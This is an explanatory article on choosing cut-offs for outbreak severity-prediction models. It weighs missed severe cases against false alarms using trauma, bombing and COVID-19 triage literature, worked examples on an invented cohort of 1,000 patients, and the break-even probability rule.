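# Weighing missed cases against false alarms in severity prediction when an outbreak outruns hospital capacity

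## Triage, severity prediction and the two kinds of error

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Hospitals depend on it whenever more people need treatment than the staff, beds or machines can serve at once. In an ordinary emergency department, a nurse does it within minutes of a patient's arrival, using a brief look and a few measurements. An outbreak of a dangerous infection strains that routine because many patients arrive with the same disease. Most will recover with little help, but a minority will need oxygen, intensive care or a ventilator, sometimes days later. Beds can also run out. Polity's *Moving target* (2026) reported that all 29 beds at one treatment centre were full in September during the Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 12,550 confirmed cases in that outbreak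 by 2 December 2026.

A severity model is a score or algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of becoming critically ill or dying. It can make two kinds of error. Under-triage, or a false negative, means failing to flag a patient who will become severely ill. Over-triage, or a false positive, means flagging a patient who will not. According to *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018), under-triage delays urgent treatment and lets patients deteriorate avoidably, while over-triage diverts time and resources from the people who need them most. The harm from over-triage is indirect, so it is easy to overlook while beds are free.

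### What goes into a severity model and what comes out

The simplest triage tools need no computer. *Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings* (Mitchell, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviews a three-colour chart that the World Health Organization developed with Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross. A health worker checks signs, symptoms and vital measurements and assigns red, yellow or green, typically in two or three minutes. This is separate from screening at the hospital door, where staff check whether an arrival might be infectious. In a study of COVID-19 patients in Papua New Guinea, the chart put 74.6% of severe and critical cases into red or yellow and the rest, about a quarter, into green.

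Goodacre, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and validation of a clinical severity score for acutely ill adults*, built PRIEST, a severity score for COVID-19, from the records of adults who came to British emergency departments with suspected infection. It adds up points for age, sex, usual level of activity, and the seven bedside observations of NEWS2, an early warning score that includes breathing rate, oxygen level and consciousness. The total runs from 0 to 29, and a higher total means a higher risk of death or organ support within 30 days. The researchers left out blood tests because waiting for results keeps patients in the department longer.

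*Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* (Knight, Ho and colleagues, 2020) introduced the 4C Mortality Score, which combines eight items, two of them from blood tests, into a score from 0 to 21 for the risk of dying in hospital. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model* (Gupta, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) presented a companion model that takes 11 inputs and directly gives the probability that a patient will need ventilatory support, enter critical care or die.

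A hospital needs a cut-off to turn a score or probability into a decision, and it flags patients who score above that value. The same score can guide several decisions, each with its own cut-off. Goodacre and colleagues suggest that patients with four points or fewer could be considered for going home, and that a higher threshold could identify patients for critical care. In their validation group of 9,118 people, 27% scored four or less, and about 2% of those died or needed organ support. Another 9% scored above 15, and 62% of those died or needed organ support.

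These models are least suited to the third decision, who gets a ventilator. Gupta and colleagues' probability combines ventilation with death and critical care, so a doctor with one ventilator and two candidates can't use it to estimate how much ventilation would help either of them. The PRIEST score has a related weakness. It was good at separating patients by whether they died without organ support (0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much worse at separating them by whether they received organ support (0.68). Three quarters of the deaths in the validation group happened without organ support. A score that works well for assessing patients on arrival can therefore be a mediocre guide to who will end up in intensive care, and anyone adopting one should check which outcome it was designed to predict.

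### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a hospital during an outbreak, and 100 of them will become severely ill. Every worked calculation from here on uses this invented cohort. The hospital has one severity model and is considering three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Severe cases found | Severe cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
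|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.60 | 455 | 95 | 5 | 360 | 20.9% |
| Middle | 0.85 | 0.85 | 220 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 38.6% |
| High | 0.60 | 0.96 | 96 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 62.5% |

At the middle cut-off, the model flags 85 patients who will become severely ill (true positives) and misses 15 (false negatives). It also flags 135 who will not (false positives) and correctly does not flag 765 (true negatives). The basic measures are all ratios of these four counts.

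Sensitivity is the share of severely ill patients whom the model flags, which at the middle cut-off is 85 of 100, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 765 of 900, which is also 0.85. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who become severely ill, here 85 of 220, or 38.6%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity start from an outcome that nobody knows at the time of the decision. Positive predictive value starts from the flag, which the doctor does know, so it gives the chance that a flagged patient will become severely ill.

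The rate of missed cases depends on the denominator. The 15 missed patients are 1.5% of all arrivals, 1.9% of the 780 unflagged, and 15% of the severely ill. All three figures are correct, but the first makes a hospital look best. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, where nurses sorted patients into five levels of urgency. By the study's definitions, nurses under-triaged only 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. But of the patients who turned out to need critical interventions, nurses placed only 65.9% in the top two levels, which means they gave roughly one in three of the sickest patients too low a priority.

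Prevalence is the share of assessed patients who will become severely ill. In the cohort it is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It depends as much on which patients come to be assessed as on the disease. *External validation of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19* reports that 3.45% of its South African emergency patients had an adverse outcome, against 22.1% in a comparable British study. Many people with mild illness in South Africa went straight to hospital because they had no telephone service to advise them first, and much of the data from there came from later waves.

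The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At the middle cut-off, where both are 0.85, it would be about 17% at the South African prevalence and about 62% at the British one.

Two further measures describe the model as a whole, whatever the cut-off. One is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks severe patients above the rest. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUROC equals the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen severe patient than to a randomly chosen non-severe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Joining the cohort's three cut-offs with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.90. This is higher than the 0.80 that the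 PRIEST score reached in validation and the 0.77 that both 4C models reached, so a hospital using scores like these should expect worse results than the table's.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% become severely ill, and the predicted risks of all 1,000 arrivals add up to about 100. Knight and colleagues' score predicted that 30.1% of the validation patients would die, and 30.1% did. Good calibration can also last. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* followed 76,588 patients through Britain's second wave and found no need to readjust either 4C model.

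A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a cancer model that had an AUROC of 0.91 but underestimated risk, with 23% more cancers occurring than it predicted. They also note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. In triage, a hospital that flags everyone above a predicted risk of, say, 10% will flag too few patients if the predictions are too low, however well the model ranks them.

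### Trading one error for the other

Raising the cut-off changes which patients are flagged but not how the model ranks them, so false alarms fall as missed cases rise. Going from the low cut-off to the middle one avoids 225 false alarms but misses 10 more severely ill patients, or about 22 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Going from the middle to the high cut-off avoids only 99 more false alarms and misses 25 more patients, or about four for each extra miss. The trade-off gets worse as the cut-off rises because the patients who lose their flag have an increasingly high predicted risk of severe illness.

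With real severity scores, too, raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more deaths. Among the 22,361 patients in Knight and colleagues' validation group, a cut-off of 9 points missed 506 of the 6,729 deaths and produced 9,599 false alarms. A cut-off of 15 reduced the false alarms to 1,601 but missed 4,172 deaths. Sax and colleagues also warn that in nurse triage, efforts to reduce under-triage may increase over-triage, and vice versa.

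Only a better model reduces both errors at once. At a threshold of more than seven points, the PRIEST score had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.58. If those figures carried over to the cohort of 1,000, the score would miss 14 severe patients, almost the same as the middle cut-off's 15, but it would raise 378 false alarms instead of 135, a gap that no choice of threshold closes.

It is less obvious how to get a better model. More sophisticated algorithms have not helped much when given similar information. Knight and colleagues trained a machine-learning model alongside their point score and gained about 0.01 of AUROC. Some studies report far better figures. In *Clinical Predictive Models for COVID-19*, Schwab, DuMont Schütte and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model on data from a hospital in São Paulo, and two of them predicted admission at points close to the cohort's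 middle and high cut-offs (sensitivity 0.82 with specificity 0.85, and 0.55 with 0.96). But the test group included only about 11 patients who needed admission, so the plausible range for the second model's sensitivity ran from 0.19 to 0.85, which is too wide for planning beds.

Gathering new information about the patient is probably a more reliable way to reduce missed cases. Mitchell and colleagues observe that triage assesses patients at a single moment, and that someone who comes in early in an illness may look well and deteriorate later. They doubt any triage tool can reach 100% sensitivity without a large loss of specificity, and they recommend reassessing patients whom staff first judged non-urgent. A second assessment some hours later can catch a missed patient without adding hundreds of false alarms at initial triage, provided the patient is still at the hospital.

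### What the flag sets off

So far, a flag from the severity model has meant more care, such as a bed, closer monitoring or a place in intensive care. This is an escalating use of the model. A false positive gives a patient a place they did not need, and the harm depends on whether someone else was waiting for it. A false negative leaves a sick patient without care.

Hospitals can also use a model to decide whom to refuse care. The model flags patients judged too unlikely to survive, and the hospital gives the bed or ventilator to someone else. Many rationing protocols have used SOFA, a score of organ dysfunction, for this purpose. A false positive is then a patient who would have survived with treatment but is denied it, and may die as a result. A false negative is a patient who gets the bed or ventilator and dies anyway, when someone else could have used it.

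The worst mistake for an individual patient is withholding care that would have saved them. This mistake is therefore a false negative when the model flags patients for more care, and a false positive when it flags patients to be refused care. A hospital worried about it should lower the cut-off in the first case and raise it in the second. The claim that a model has "few false positives" is almost useless unless readers know what happens to the patients it flags.

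In Knight and colleagues' study, 4,158 patients scored 15 or more. Of these, 2,557 died in hospital, and the study counted the other 1,601 as survivors. If hospitals had used the score to trigger closer observation, those 1,601 people would have received more attention than they turned out to need. If hospitals had used the same cut-off to refuse treatment, they would have turned all 1,601 away. Some would have lived anyway, since not all of them needed intensive care, so 1,601 is an upper limit on the extra deaths, not an estimate. Knight and colleagues proposed the score as a guide to decisions such as escalating treatment.

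Wrong predictions are also hard to detect when hospitals use them to refuse treatment. If a hospital withholds treatment because a model predicts death, the patient may die for lack of treatment, and the prediction is then recorded as correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after a hospital adopts it while making patients worse off. When hospitals use a model to escalate care instead, a correct prediction can look wrong, because a flagged patient whom early treatment saves from deteriorating is recorded as a false alarm.

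## Deciding how much worse a missed patient is than a false alarm

At the middle cut-off, the hospital in the worked example misses 15 severely ill patients and raises 135 false alarms. Whether that balance is acceptable depends on how bad the hospital considers a miss compared with a false alarm. The cost ratio expresses this judgement as the harm of one miss (a false negative) divided by the harm of one false alarm (a false positive). A hospital with a cost ratio of 10 would accept up to ten extra false alarms to avoid one miss.

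The ratio can be rough. In the cohort, lowering the cut-off from high to middle adds about four false alarms for each extra patient found, and lowering it again adds about 22. The middle cut-off therefore does the least total harm for any ratio between about 4 and 22. A committee split between 8 and 15 doesn't need to resolve the difference, because both ratios lead to the middle cut-off, but one split between 15 and 40 does, because 40 leads to the low cut-off.

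### How each error does harm

Suppose the model misses a man with early pneumonia. Staff send him home, or put him on an ordinary ward where nurses check his oxygen level less often. When it drops, nobody notices for some hours, so he starts oxygen late. By the time a doctor asks for an intensive care bed, he is sicker and the transfer is riskier, and he may die of an illness that earlier treatment would have stopped. Somebody may still catch the error at each step. A miss is therefore less harmful on a ward with regular observations than when the patient goes home far from the hospital, and a hospital that improves its follow-up makes a miss less harmful relative to a false alarm.

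Trauma care gives some idea of the size of this harm. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study by Tignanelli and colleagues of injured patients who met the criteria for a full trauma team. The death rate was 30% among those who did not get one and 21% among those who did. If the lack of a full team caused the whole difference, there was about one extra death for every 11 patients missed. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the few under-triaged patients in the citing paper's own data all survived.

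At the least, a false alarm gives a bed, a nurse's time and perhaps an ambulance to a patient who would have recovered anyway. Fuller, Howes and colleagues (2024) write in *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* that over-triage in English trauma care also delays other patients' entry to emergency departments and separates people from their families for no benefit. In an outbreak, staff often have to act before test results come back, so a false alarm can also put someone with an ordinary fever on an isolation ward, where they may catch the disease from infectious patients. With an infection as dangerous as Ebola, that risk could outweigh the other harms of a false alarm.

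The remaining harm from a false alarm falls on other patients. If a falsely flagged patient takes the last bed, the next severely ill arrival waits or goes without. This almost never happens while half the beds are empty, but it becomes more likely as they fill. Suppose that a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm while beds are free, and that once the hospital is full, one false alarm in ten keeps out a patient who suffers as much as a missed patient would. Each false alarm then does a tenth of the harm of a miss on top of the original thirtieth, so the ratio drops from 30 to 7.5. In the cohort, that moves the best choice from the low cut-off to the middle one, though neither the disease nor the model has changed. A ratio that a committee set in a quiet month can therefore be four times too high when the hospital is full.

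### Evidence from bombings that over-triage costs lives

The best-known evidence that false alarms cause deaths comes from terrorist attacks. *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988) reviewed 220 incidents with 3,357 casualties. Across the major bombings, differences in over-triage (false alarms) accounted for about 85% of the variation in death rates among the critically injured.

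Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, compared ten bombings or groups of bombings from 1969 to 1995, several of them already in the earlier review. For each, Frykberg calculated over-triage, the share of people sent for immediate care who were not critically injured, and critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who later died. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 80% and critical mortality from 0% to 37%. The two rose together almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect line. Frykberg's explanation is that lightly injured people swamp the hospital, so staff are slow to find the few who need treatment at once.

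That line is based on small numbers. The ten entries include 294 critically injured people and 37 deaths in total. In the Old Bailey bombing in London, one of the four critically injured people died, so one more death would have doubled the rate from 25% to 50%.

Distance from hospitals could also explain part of the correlation between over-triage and critical mortality. The 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut had the highest rates of both, but six of its seven late deaths were among people who waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Beirut and Cu Chi, a US base in Vietnam, had little hospital care nearby. Staff there had to evacuate everyone, which counts as over-triage, and the long journeys delayed treatment. Distance can't explain all of the correlation, though, because leaving out those two events lowers it only to about 0.90.

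A harder problem is that Frykberg's over-triage, the share of flags that are wrong, changes with prevalence, as positive predictive value does. Guildford and Craigavon had the lowest over-triage, and about a third of their survivors were critically injured. At the Old Bailey, only 2.5% of survivors were critically injured, and over-triage reached 79%.

Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, used a simulation to separate these causes. Casualties arrived one after another, and a triage step labelled each as critical or non-critical. They were treated in staffed trauma bays linked to operating rooms, which became free again after each use, and a critically injured patient's risk of death depended on time. When the researchers raised over-triage in different ways, mortality among critical patients rose, fell or showed a mixed pattern,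 depending on the cause of the increase.

In the cohort, 61% of flags at the middle cut-off are false. Switching to the low cut-off raises the share to 79%, but staff find ten more severe patients. If twice as many mildly ill people arrive instead, the share rises to 76% with no benefit to anyone, and the same 85 severe patients compete with 270 false alarms. If the number of severe patients halves instead, the share is also 76%, but each severe patient has a better chance of a bed. A hospital that tracked only its over-triage rate could not tell these situations apart. In every scenario that Hupert and colleagues ran, the number of critical patients per available treatment place affected deaths more than over-triage did.

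Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, including Frykberg, replied in 2008 under the same title and answered "yes". They objected that real casualties almost never arrive in an orderly sequence, and that few critical casualties need the operating rooms that the simulation tied to its trauma bays. They also noted that hospital staff sort patients repeatedly and so catch earlier mistakes. After adding four events from 2001 to 2007, they found that over-triage had been less harmful in recent urban disasters than in earlier or rural ones, for reasons they could not identify. But they held that enough casualties will overwhelm any system, and that deaths among the critically injured then rise.

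Hupert and colleagues replied that extra non-critical casualties also increased deaths in their model, but that the relation was not a straight line and depended on the number of critical patients per treatment bay. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both expect false alarms to do little damage while there is spare capacity and much more as it runs out. The assumption to drop is the straight line, which implies that over-triage raises deaths at the same rate however many beds are free. Frykberg's own paper cites a simulation by Hirshberg and colleagues in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes.

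That mechanism should carry over to an outbreak, but the percentages should not. Casualties from a bombing arrive within hours. In an outbreak, a falsely flagged patient can hold a bed for days while new patients keep coming, which makes displacement worse. But the hospital usually has time to open more beds and reassess patients. In the computer model in *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty*, repeated triage at 80% accuracy delayed the saturation of trauma teams about as well as a single perfect round. Misses are probably harder to avoid in an outbreak, because some infected patients deteriorate only after triage. Bomb victims arrive already injured, and Frykberg found no reported under-triage in the bombings.

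### Targets without a stated price

Trauma services have faced this trade-off for decades, and they have tended to set a limit for each error without weighing one against the other. The American College of Surgeons recommended in 2006 that over-triage stay between 30% and 50% and under-triage below 5–10%, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*. In 2014 the College tightened the over-triage limit to 25–35%. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, give the College's target as a sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 65–75%.

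Such limits are hard to turn into a cost ratio, partly because over-triage has two meanings. If 35% is a share of the people who are not severely ill, it would allow 315 false alarms in the cohort. If it is a share of the patients flagged, as in Frykberg's comparison, a hospital that found 95 severe patients could raise only 51 false alarms. Neither definition accounts for how many beds are free.

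Fuller, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *'Endless variation on a theme'*, found that none of 53 trauma triage tools, 19 of them British, defined major trauma or stated what balance of sensitivity and specificity it aimed for. Experts had drawn up about 80% of the tools as checklists, with no sign of statistical modelling. The designers still set a balance through how many criteria they listed and how strict they made each one.

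That unstated balance can shift under pressure. During COVID-19, London Ambulance Service and several other British services introduced revised tools to protect the emergency departments of major trauma centres, and kept using them after the pandemic eased. Fuller, Holt and colleagues read this as a sign that the new tools perform well enough, but it could equally mean that nobody counted the extra missed patients.

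### Ways of getting a number

The quickest method is to ask a panel of experts. To design a national trauma tool for England, Fuller, Howes and colleagues began with a Delphi survey, in which specialists answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers each time. They invited 91 people; 54 answered the first round and 32 the last. Eleven clinicians then met for a day in 2019 to review the evidence on accuracy and cost-effectiveness. Through discussion, they reached a position all of them could accept, including a target for the tool's accuracy. At a second meeting in 2021 they narrowed several criteria to reduce false alarms.

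A day's meeting is feasible even in an outbreak, but clinicians see the harm of a missed patient much more clearly than the harm of a false alarm. A doctor who misses a patient is likely to hear about it, but when a patient finds no bed, nobody traces that back to a particular false alarm. In interviews for *Navigating the Complexity of Lung Cancer Surveillance Practices*, most clinicians wanted a threshold that errs towards false positives, and one wanted modelling to find the ideal threshold. A panel in an outbreak should probably include someone whose job is finding beds.

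Researchers can also ask people directly how many false alarms they would accept. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* asked family doctors how many urgent referrals without cancer they would accept for one cancer diagnosis. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* offered people a bowel scan that found more cancers but raised more false alarms, and looked for the point at which they no longer thought it worthwhile. In the pilot, people on average accepted a fall in specificity from 95% to 50% in return for ten percentage points more sensitivity. In the cohort of 1,000, the same exchange would find 10 more severe patients and raise 405 more false alarms, or about 40 false alarms for each extra patient found. If only 1% of the people assessed had the disease, the ratio would be about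 445. Answers in percentages can therefore be converted into false alarms per extra patient found only if the prevalence is known.

People accept more false positives when the question is about deaths. Participants in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* would accept 205 extra false positives for each life saved. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* reviews an American survey of 479 people in which 80% would accept 100 false positives per life saved, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. These figures are per life saved, and most patients whom a severity model misses do not die because of it. If catching 11 severe patients saves one life, as in the trauma comparison, 205 false positives per life saved is about 19 per severe patient caught.

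Even after that conversion, the screening figures are a poor guide for a full hospital. A false positive in cancer screening brings worry and further tests to the same person who might have benefited, but a false alarm in a full hospital can take a bed from another patient. Researchers surveying people about an outbreak would have to describe that waiting patient, and they should ask the question twice, once for a hospital with free beds and once for a full one.

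Health economists estimate the two harms separately and put them on a common scale. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) uses the cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. The researchers simulated injured patients whom paramedics take either to a major trauma centre or to a local hospital. Severely injured patients treated only at a local hospital had a 25% higher risk of dying within 30 days. About a third of the missed patients transferred to a centre later and got the full benefit. Patients without severe injuries gained nothing from a centre, and treating them there cost more.

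Pollard and colleagues compared nine tools in this way. English decision makers usually pay £20,000 to £30,000 for a QALY. At the bottom of that range, the best tool found only 28.4% of severe injuries, with a specificity of 88.6%. Near the top, the best tool found 87.5%, with a specificity of 62.8%. In the simulation, 9.1% of patients were severely injured. At that rate, switching from the first tool to the second adds about four false alarms for each extra severely injured patient found. So a difference of less than £10,000 in what a payer will spend per QALY determines whether the recommended tool misses most severe injuries or one in eight. The results also changed with the cost of admission to a trauma centre. A major strength of the method is that it makes every assumption explicit, so others can challenge it. But it values a bed in money, and in a surge a hospital may be unable to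 buy another staffed bed at any price.

How much worse a service considers a miss than a false alarm can also be inferred from the tool it chooses. Fuller, Baird and colleagues tested an old and a current version of the London ambulance tool on the same patients. The current version had lower sensitivity (45% against 56%) and higher specificity (90% against 86%). In that study, 3.1% of patients had major trauma. At that rate, switching to the current version avoids about ten false alarms for each extra miss. A service that prefers the current version is acting as if a miss were no worse than about ten false alarms.

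This inference holds only if someone weighed the numbers before choosing, and often nobody has. Jerome, Savage and Pietrosanu (2025), in *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients During Mass-Casualty Incident*, state that missing a critical patient matters more than a false alarm, but not by how much. They then chose a cut-off by the Youden index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Since 29% of their patients were in the most urgent group, this amounts to treating a miss as about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio they probably would not have chosen if asked for one. The resulting cut-off missed 47% of the most urgent group.

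Existing practice also varies a great deal. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* reports over-triage of 81% at one trauma centre and 95% at another, or roughly 4 and 20 false alarms for each seriously injured child. These are averages, which understate how many false alarms are added for each further patient found as the cut-off is lowered. At the cohort's middle cut-off there are 1.6 false alarms for each severe patient found, but moving down to it from the high cut-off adds about four for each additional severe patient.

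### Choosing a tool from a range of ratios

A hospital that can't agree on one ratio can still ask which tool is best over a range. Fuller, Baird and colleagues did this for 22 trauma tools, using ambulance records of 2,607 adults from four English regions in the winter of 2019–20. Of these, 928 had injuries that would benefit from fast specialist care. No tool came near the American target of 95% sensitivity. Four offered the best specificity for a given sensitivity:

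| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| MATTS specific | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| MATTS balanced | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| MATTS sensitive | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The MATTS specific tool was the best choice for anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false positives for each true positive, which amounts to judging a missed patient 6 to 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A service with a higher ratio would be better served by a more sensitive tool. The study did not try to establish that a ratio in this range is right. On that question, Fuller, Baird and colleagues pointed to earlier economic evaluations, which favoured high specificity.

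Major trauma is so rare that a service willing to accept a dozen false alarms per patient found would still choose a tool that misses 63% of cases. Of every 1,000 injured patients in the study, about 969 did not have major trauma, so losing a percentage point of specificity adds nearly ten false alarms, while gaining a point of sensitivity finds only about a third of a patient. In the outbreak cohort, where one arrival in ten becomes severely ill and the model is more accurate, every ratio from 6 to 16 leads to the middle cut-off, which finds 85% of severe patients. An outbreak hospital could start with the same range of ratios, but accepting 37% sensitivity as well would be a serious mistake.

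### Who should choose

Better data on delay, infection and death can narrow the range of plausible ratios, but they can't determine the ratio, because choosing one means weighing harm to one person against harm to another. People disagree about who is entitled to do that.

The argument for letting clinicians decide is that they know what happens to patients after each kind of error. In the English trauma project, the panel of eleven clinicians set the target accuracy. Groups of patients and members of the public saw the proposed tool afterwards and received it favourably. But judging whether a finished tool seems acceptable is much easier than deciding how many missed patients to tolerate, and the groups were consulted too late to change that decision.

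Hospitals and ambulance services know how full they are today, and they can act without waiting for a national committee, as the London service did in the pandemic. But they also have an interest in the result, because every false alarm occupies a hospital bed, while a missed patient who dies at home never uses one. And if each hospital sets its own ratio, two people with the same illness can get different care depending on where they live.

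A government can set one ratio for everybody and answer for it to voters. English decision makers already do something similar without naming a ratio, since the amount they will pay for a QALY determines which of Pollard and colleagues' tools ranks best. But a national ratio that was right in March may no longer suit a hospital that filled up in April.

Members of the public have the most at stake, because any of them could be the missed patient or the one left without a bed, but their answers are hard to use directly. In the American survey, large groups gave answers above and below 500 false positives per life saved. People who have never seen a full ward also probably find it easier to imagine being missed than being turned away for lack of a bed.

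It would probably work best to divide the job. Clinicians and analysts estimate the harms. Before the outbreak, a public body consults the public on the trade-off, including what it means when the ward is full. It then decides how to weigh the harms and publishes both the ratio and a rule for lowering it as beds fill. The hospital supplies the bed count. If the rule lowers the ratio from 30 to 7.5, the triage nurse at a full hospital can apply a decision that others have already made and can be held accountable for.

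## Turning the cost ratio into a model and a cut-off

A triage nurse needs a cut-off, not just a cost ratio of 10:1, to decide whether to flag a patient with a predicted risk of 14%. If the hospital has a place for everyone it flags and the model's probabilities are right, the cut-off depends only on the cost ratio. A shortage of beds changes the rule.

### The break-even probability

Take a patient whose chance of becoming severely ill is p. Leaving this patient unflagged does harm only if the illness turns severe, so the expected harm is p times the harm of a miss. Flagging does harm only if the patient would have recovered anyway, so the expected harm is (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as R false alarms, the two expected harms are p × R and 1 − p, and they are equal when

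p = 1 / (1 + R)

This is the break-even probability. Flagging does less expected harm than not flagging when a patient's risk is above it, and more when the risk is below it. A ratio of 10:1 gives 1/11, or 9.1%. The patient with a 14% risk should therefore be flagged, because the expected harm of not flagging them is equivalent to 1.4 false alarms, compared with 0.86 for flagging them.

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is the usual reference for this rule in machine learning. It also counts the costs of correct decisions, which matter because finding a sick patient does not remove all the harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ovarian cancer, with harm measured as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications. The harm is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer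 that doctors find, and 5 for an unnecessary operation. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 to the harm, which makes the ratio 16:1 and the break-even probability about 6%.

Elkan also warns against measuring harms from different baselines. A hospital would make this mistake if it counted an occupied bed as a harm of false alarms but not of correct flags. If a miss does ten units of harm and an occupied bed does one, the ratio is 9:1 rather than 10:1, because correctly flagging the missed patient would also have filled a bed.

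The cohort's three cut-offs divide the 1,000 arrivals into four groups with very different risks:

| Group | Patients | Severe cases | Risk | Worth flagging if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high cut-off | 96 | 60 | 62.5% | 0.6 |
| Between middle and high | 124 | 25 | 20.2% | 4.0 |
| Between low and middle | 235 | 10 | 4.3% | 22.5 |
| Below the low cut-off | 545 | 5 | 0.9% | 108 |

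As before, the high cut-off does the least harm up to a ratio of about 4:1, where a missed case counts as four times as harmful as a false alarm. The middle cut-off does the least harm from there up to 22.5:1, and the low one above that. Past 108:1, the hospital should flag everybody and stop using the model. At 10:1, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the total harm is 436 at the high cut-off, 285 at the middle and 410 at the low.

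The rule applies to the last patients flagged, not to the average of all flagged patients. At the low cut-off, 20.9% of flagged patients become severely ill, which is above the 9.1% threshold. But the 235 patients added by this cut-off have a risk of only 4.3%, so they are not worth flagging at a cost ratio of 10:1.

### When the predicted risks are wrong

The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose the model's predictions are only a third of the true risks. The 124 patients between the middle and high cut-offs, whose true risk is about 20%, get predictions of about 7% and are no longer flagged, and 25 of them become severely ill. A prediction of 9.1% corresponds to a true risk of 27%, so the hospital is acting on a ratio of about 2.7:1 instead of the 10:1 in its written policy. If the predictions for low-risk patients are instead three times too high, the same cut-off corresponds to a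 true risk of 3%. The hospital is then acting on a ratio of 32:1, and 235 more patients are flagged.

Nobody at the bedside would notice either error, because the number in the policy hasn't changed. The remedy is to compare predictions with outcomes around the cut-off. For a model that ranks patients well but gives inaccurate probabilities, Elkan suggests using the data to find the output at which the observed risk matches the target. The same method works for point scores such as PRIEST, which give no probability. The hospital tabulates the share of severe cases at each score and puts the cut-off where that share passes 9.1%.

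### Ratios hidden in common habits

Many developers never choose a ratio, but every cut-off is the best one for some ratio, so they apply one anyway.

The simplest approach is to flag patients whose predicted risk is above 0.5, the default in much software. This treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. When severe cases are rare, few patients have a predicted risk that high, so the model misses most severe cases. In *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification*, sensitivity at this cut-off was 12.8% for deaths within a year of hip-fracture surgery and 8.2% for deaths within 30 days.

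Maximising the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) also implies a cost ratio, although it looks more neutral. In the cohort, finding one more severe patient raises sensitivity by 1/100, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900, so one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. In general the ratio is (1 − prevalence)/prevalence, which is 9:1 at 10% prevalence and about 20:1 at 4.8%. The matching break-even probability equals the prevalence.

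Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves this and objects that how people weigh the two errors is unlikely to change with the population. It would be odd for a cancer doctor to mind a missed lung tumour less in men because men get more of them. Smits allows that the index can suit a health system in which a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment in a low-prevalence group but to invasive treatment in a high-prevalence group. Severity models in an outbreak don't fit that pattern, because a flag leads to a hospital bed whatever the prevalence.

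The choice of cut-off can make a large difference. In Wynants and colleagues' ovarian data, 41% of the women had cancer, and a cut-off set at that prevalence had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 88%. The 6% cut-off derived from the harms had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%. The extra false alarms were worth accepting because a missed cancer was counted as 16 times as harmful as a false alarm.

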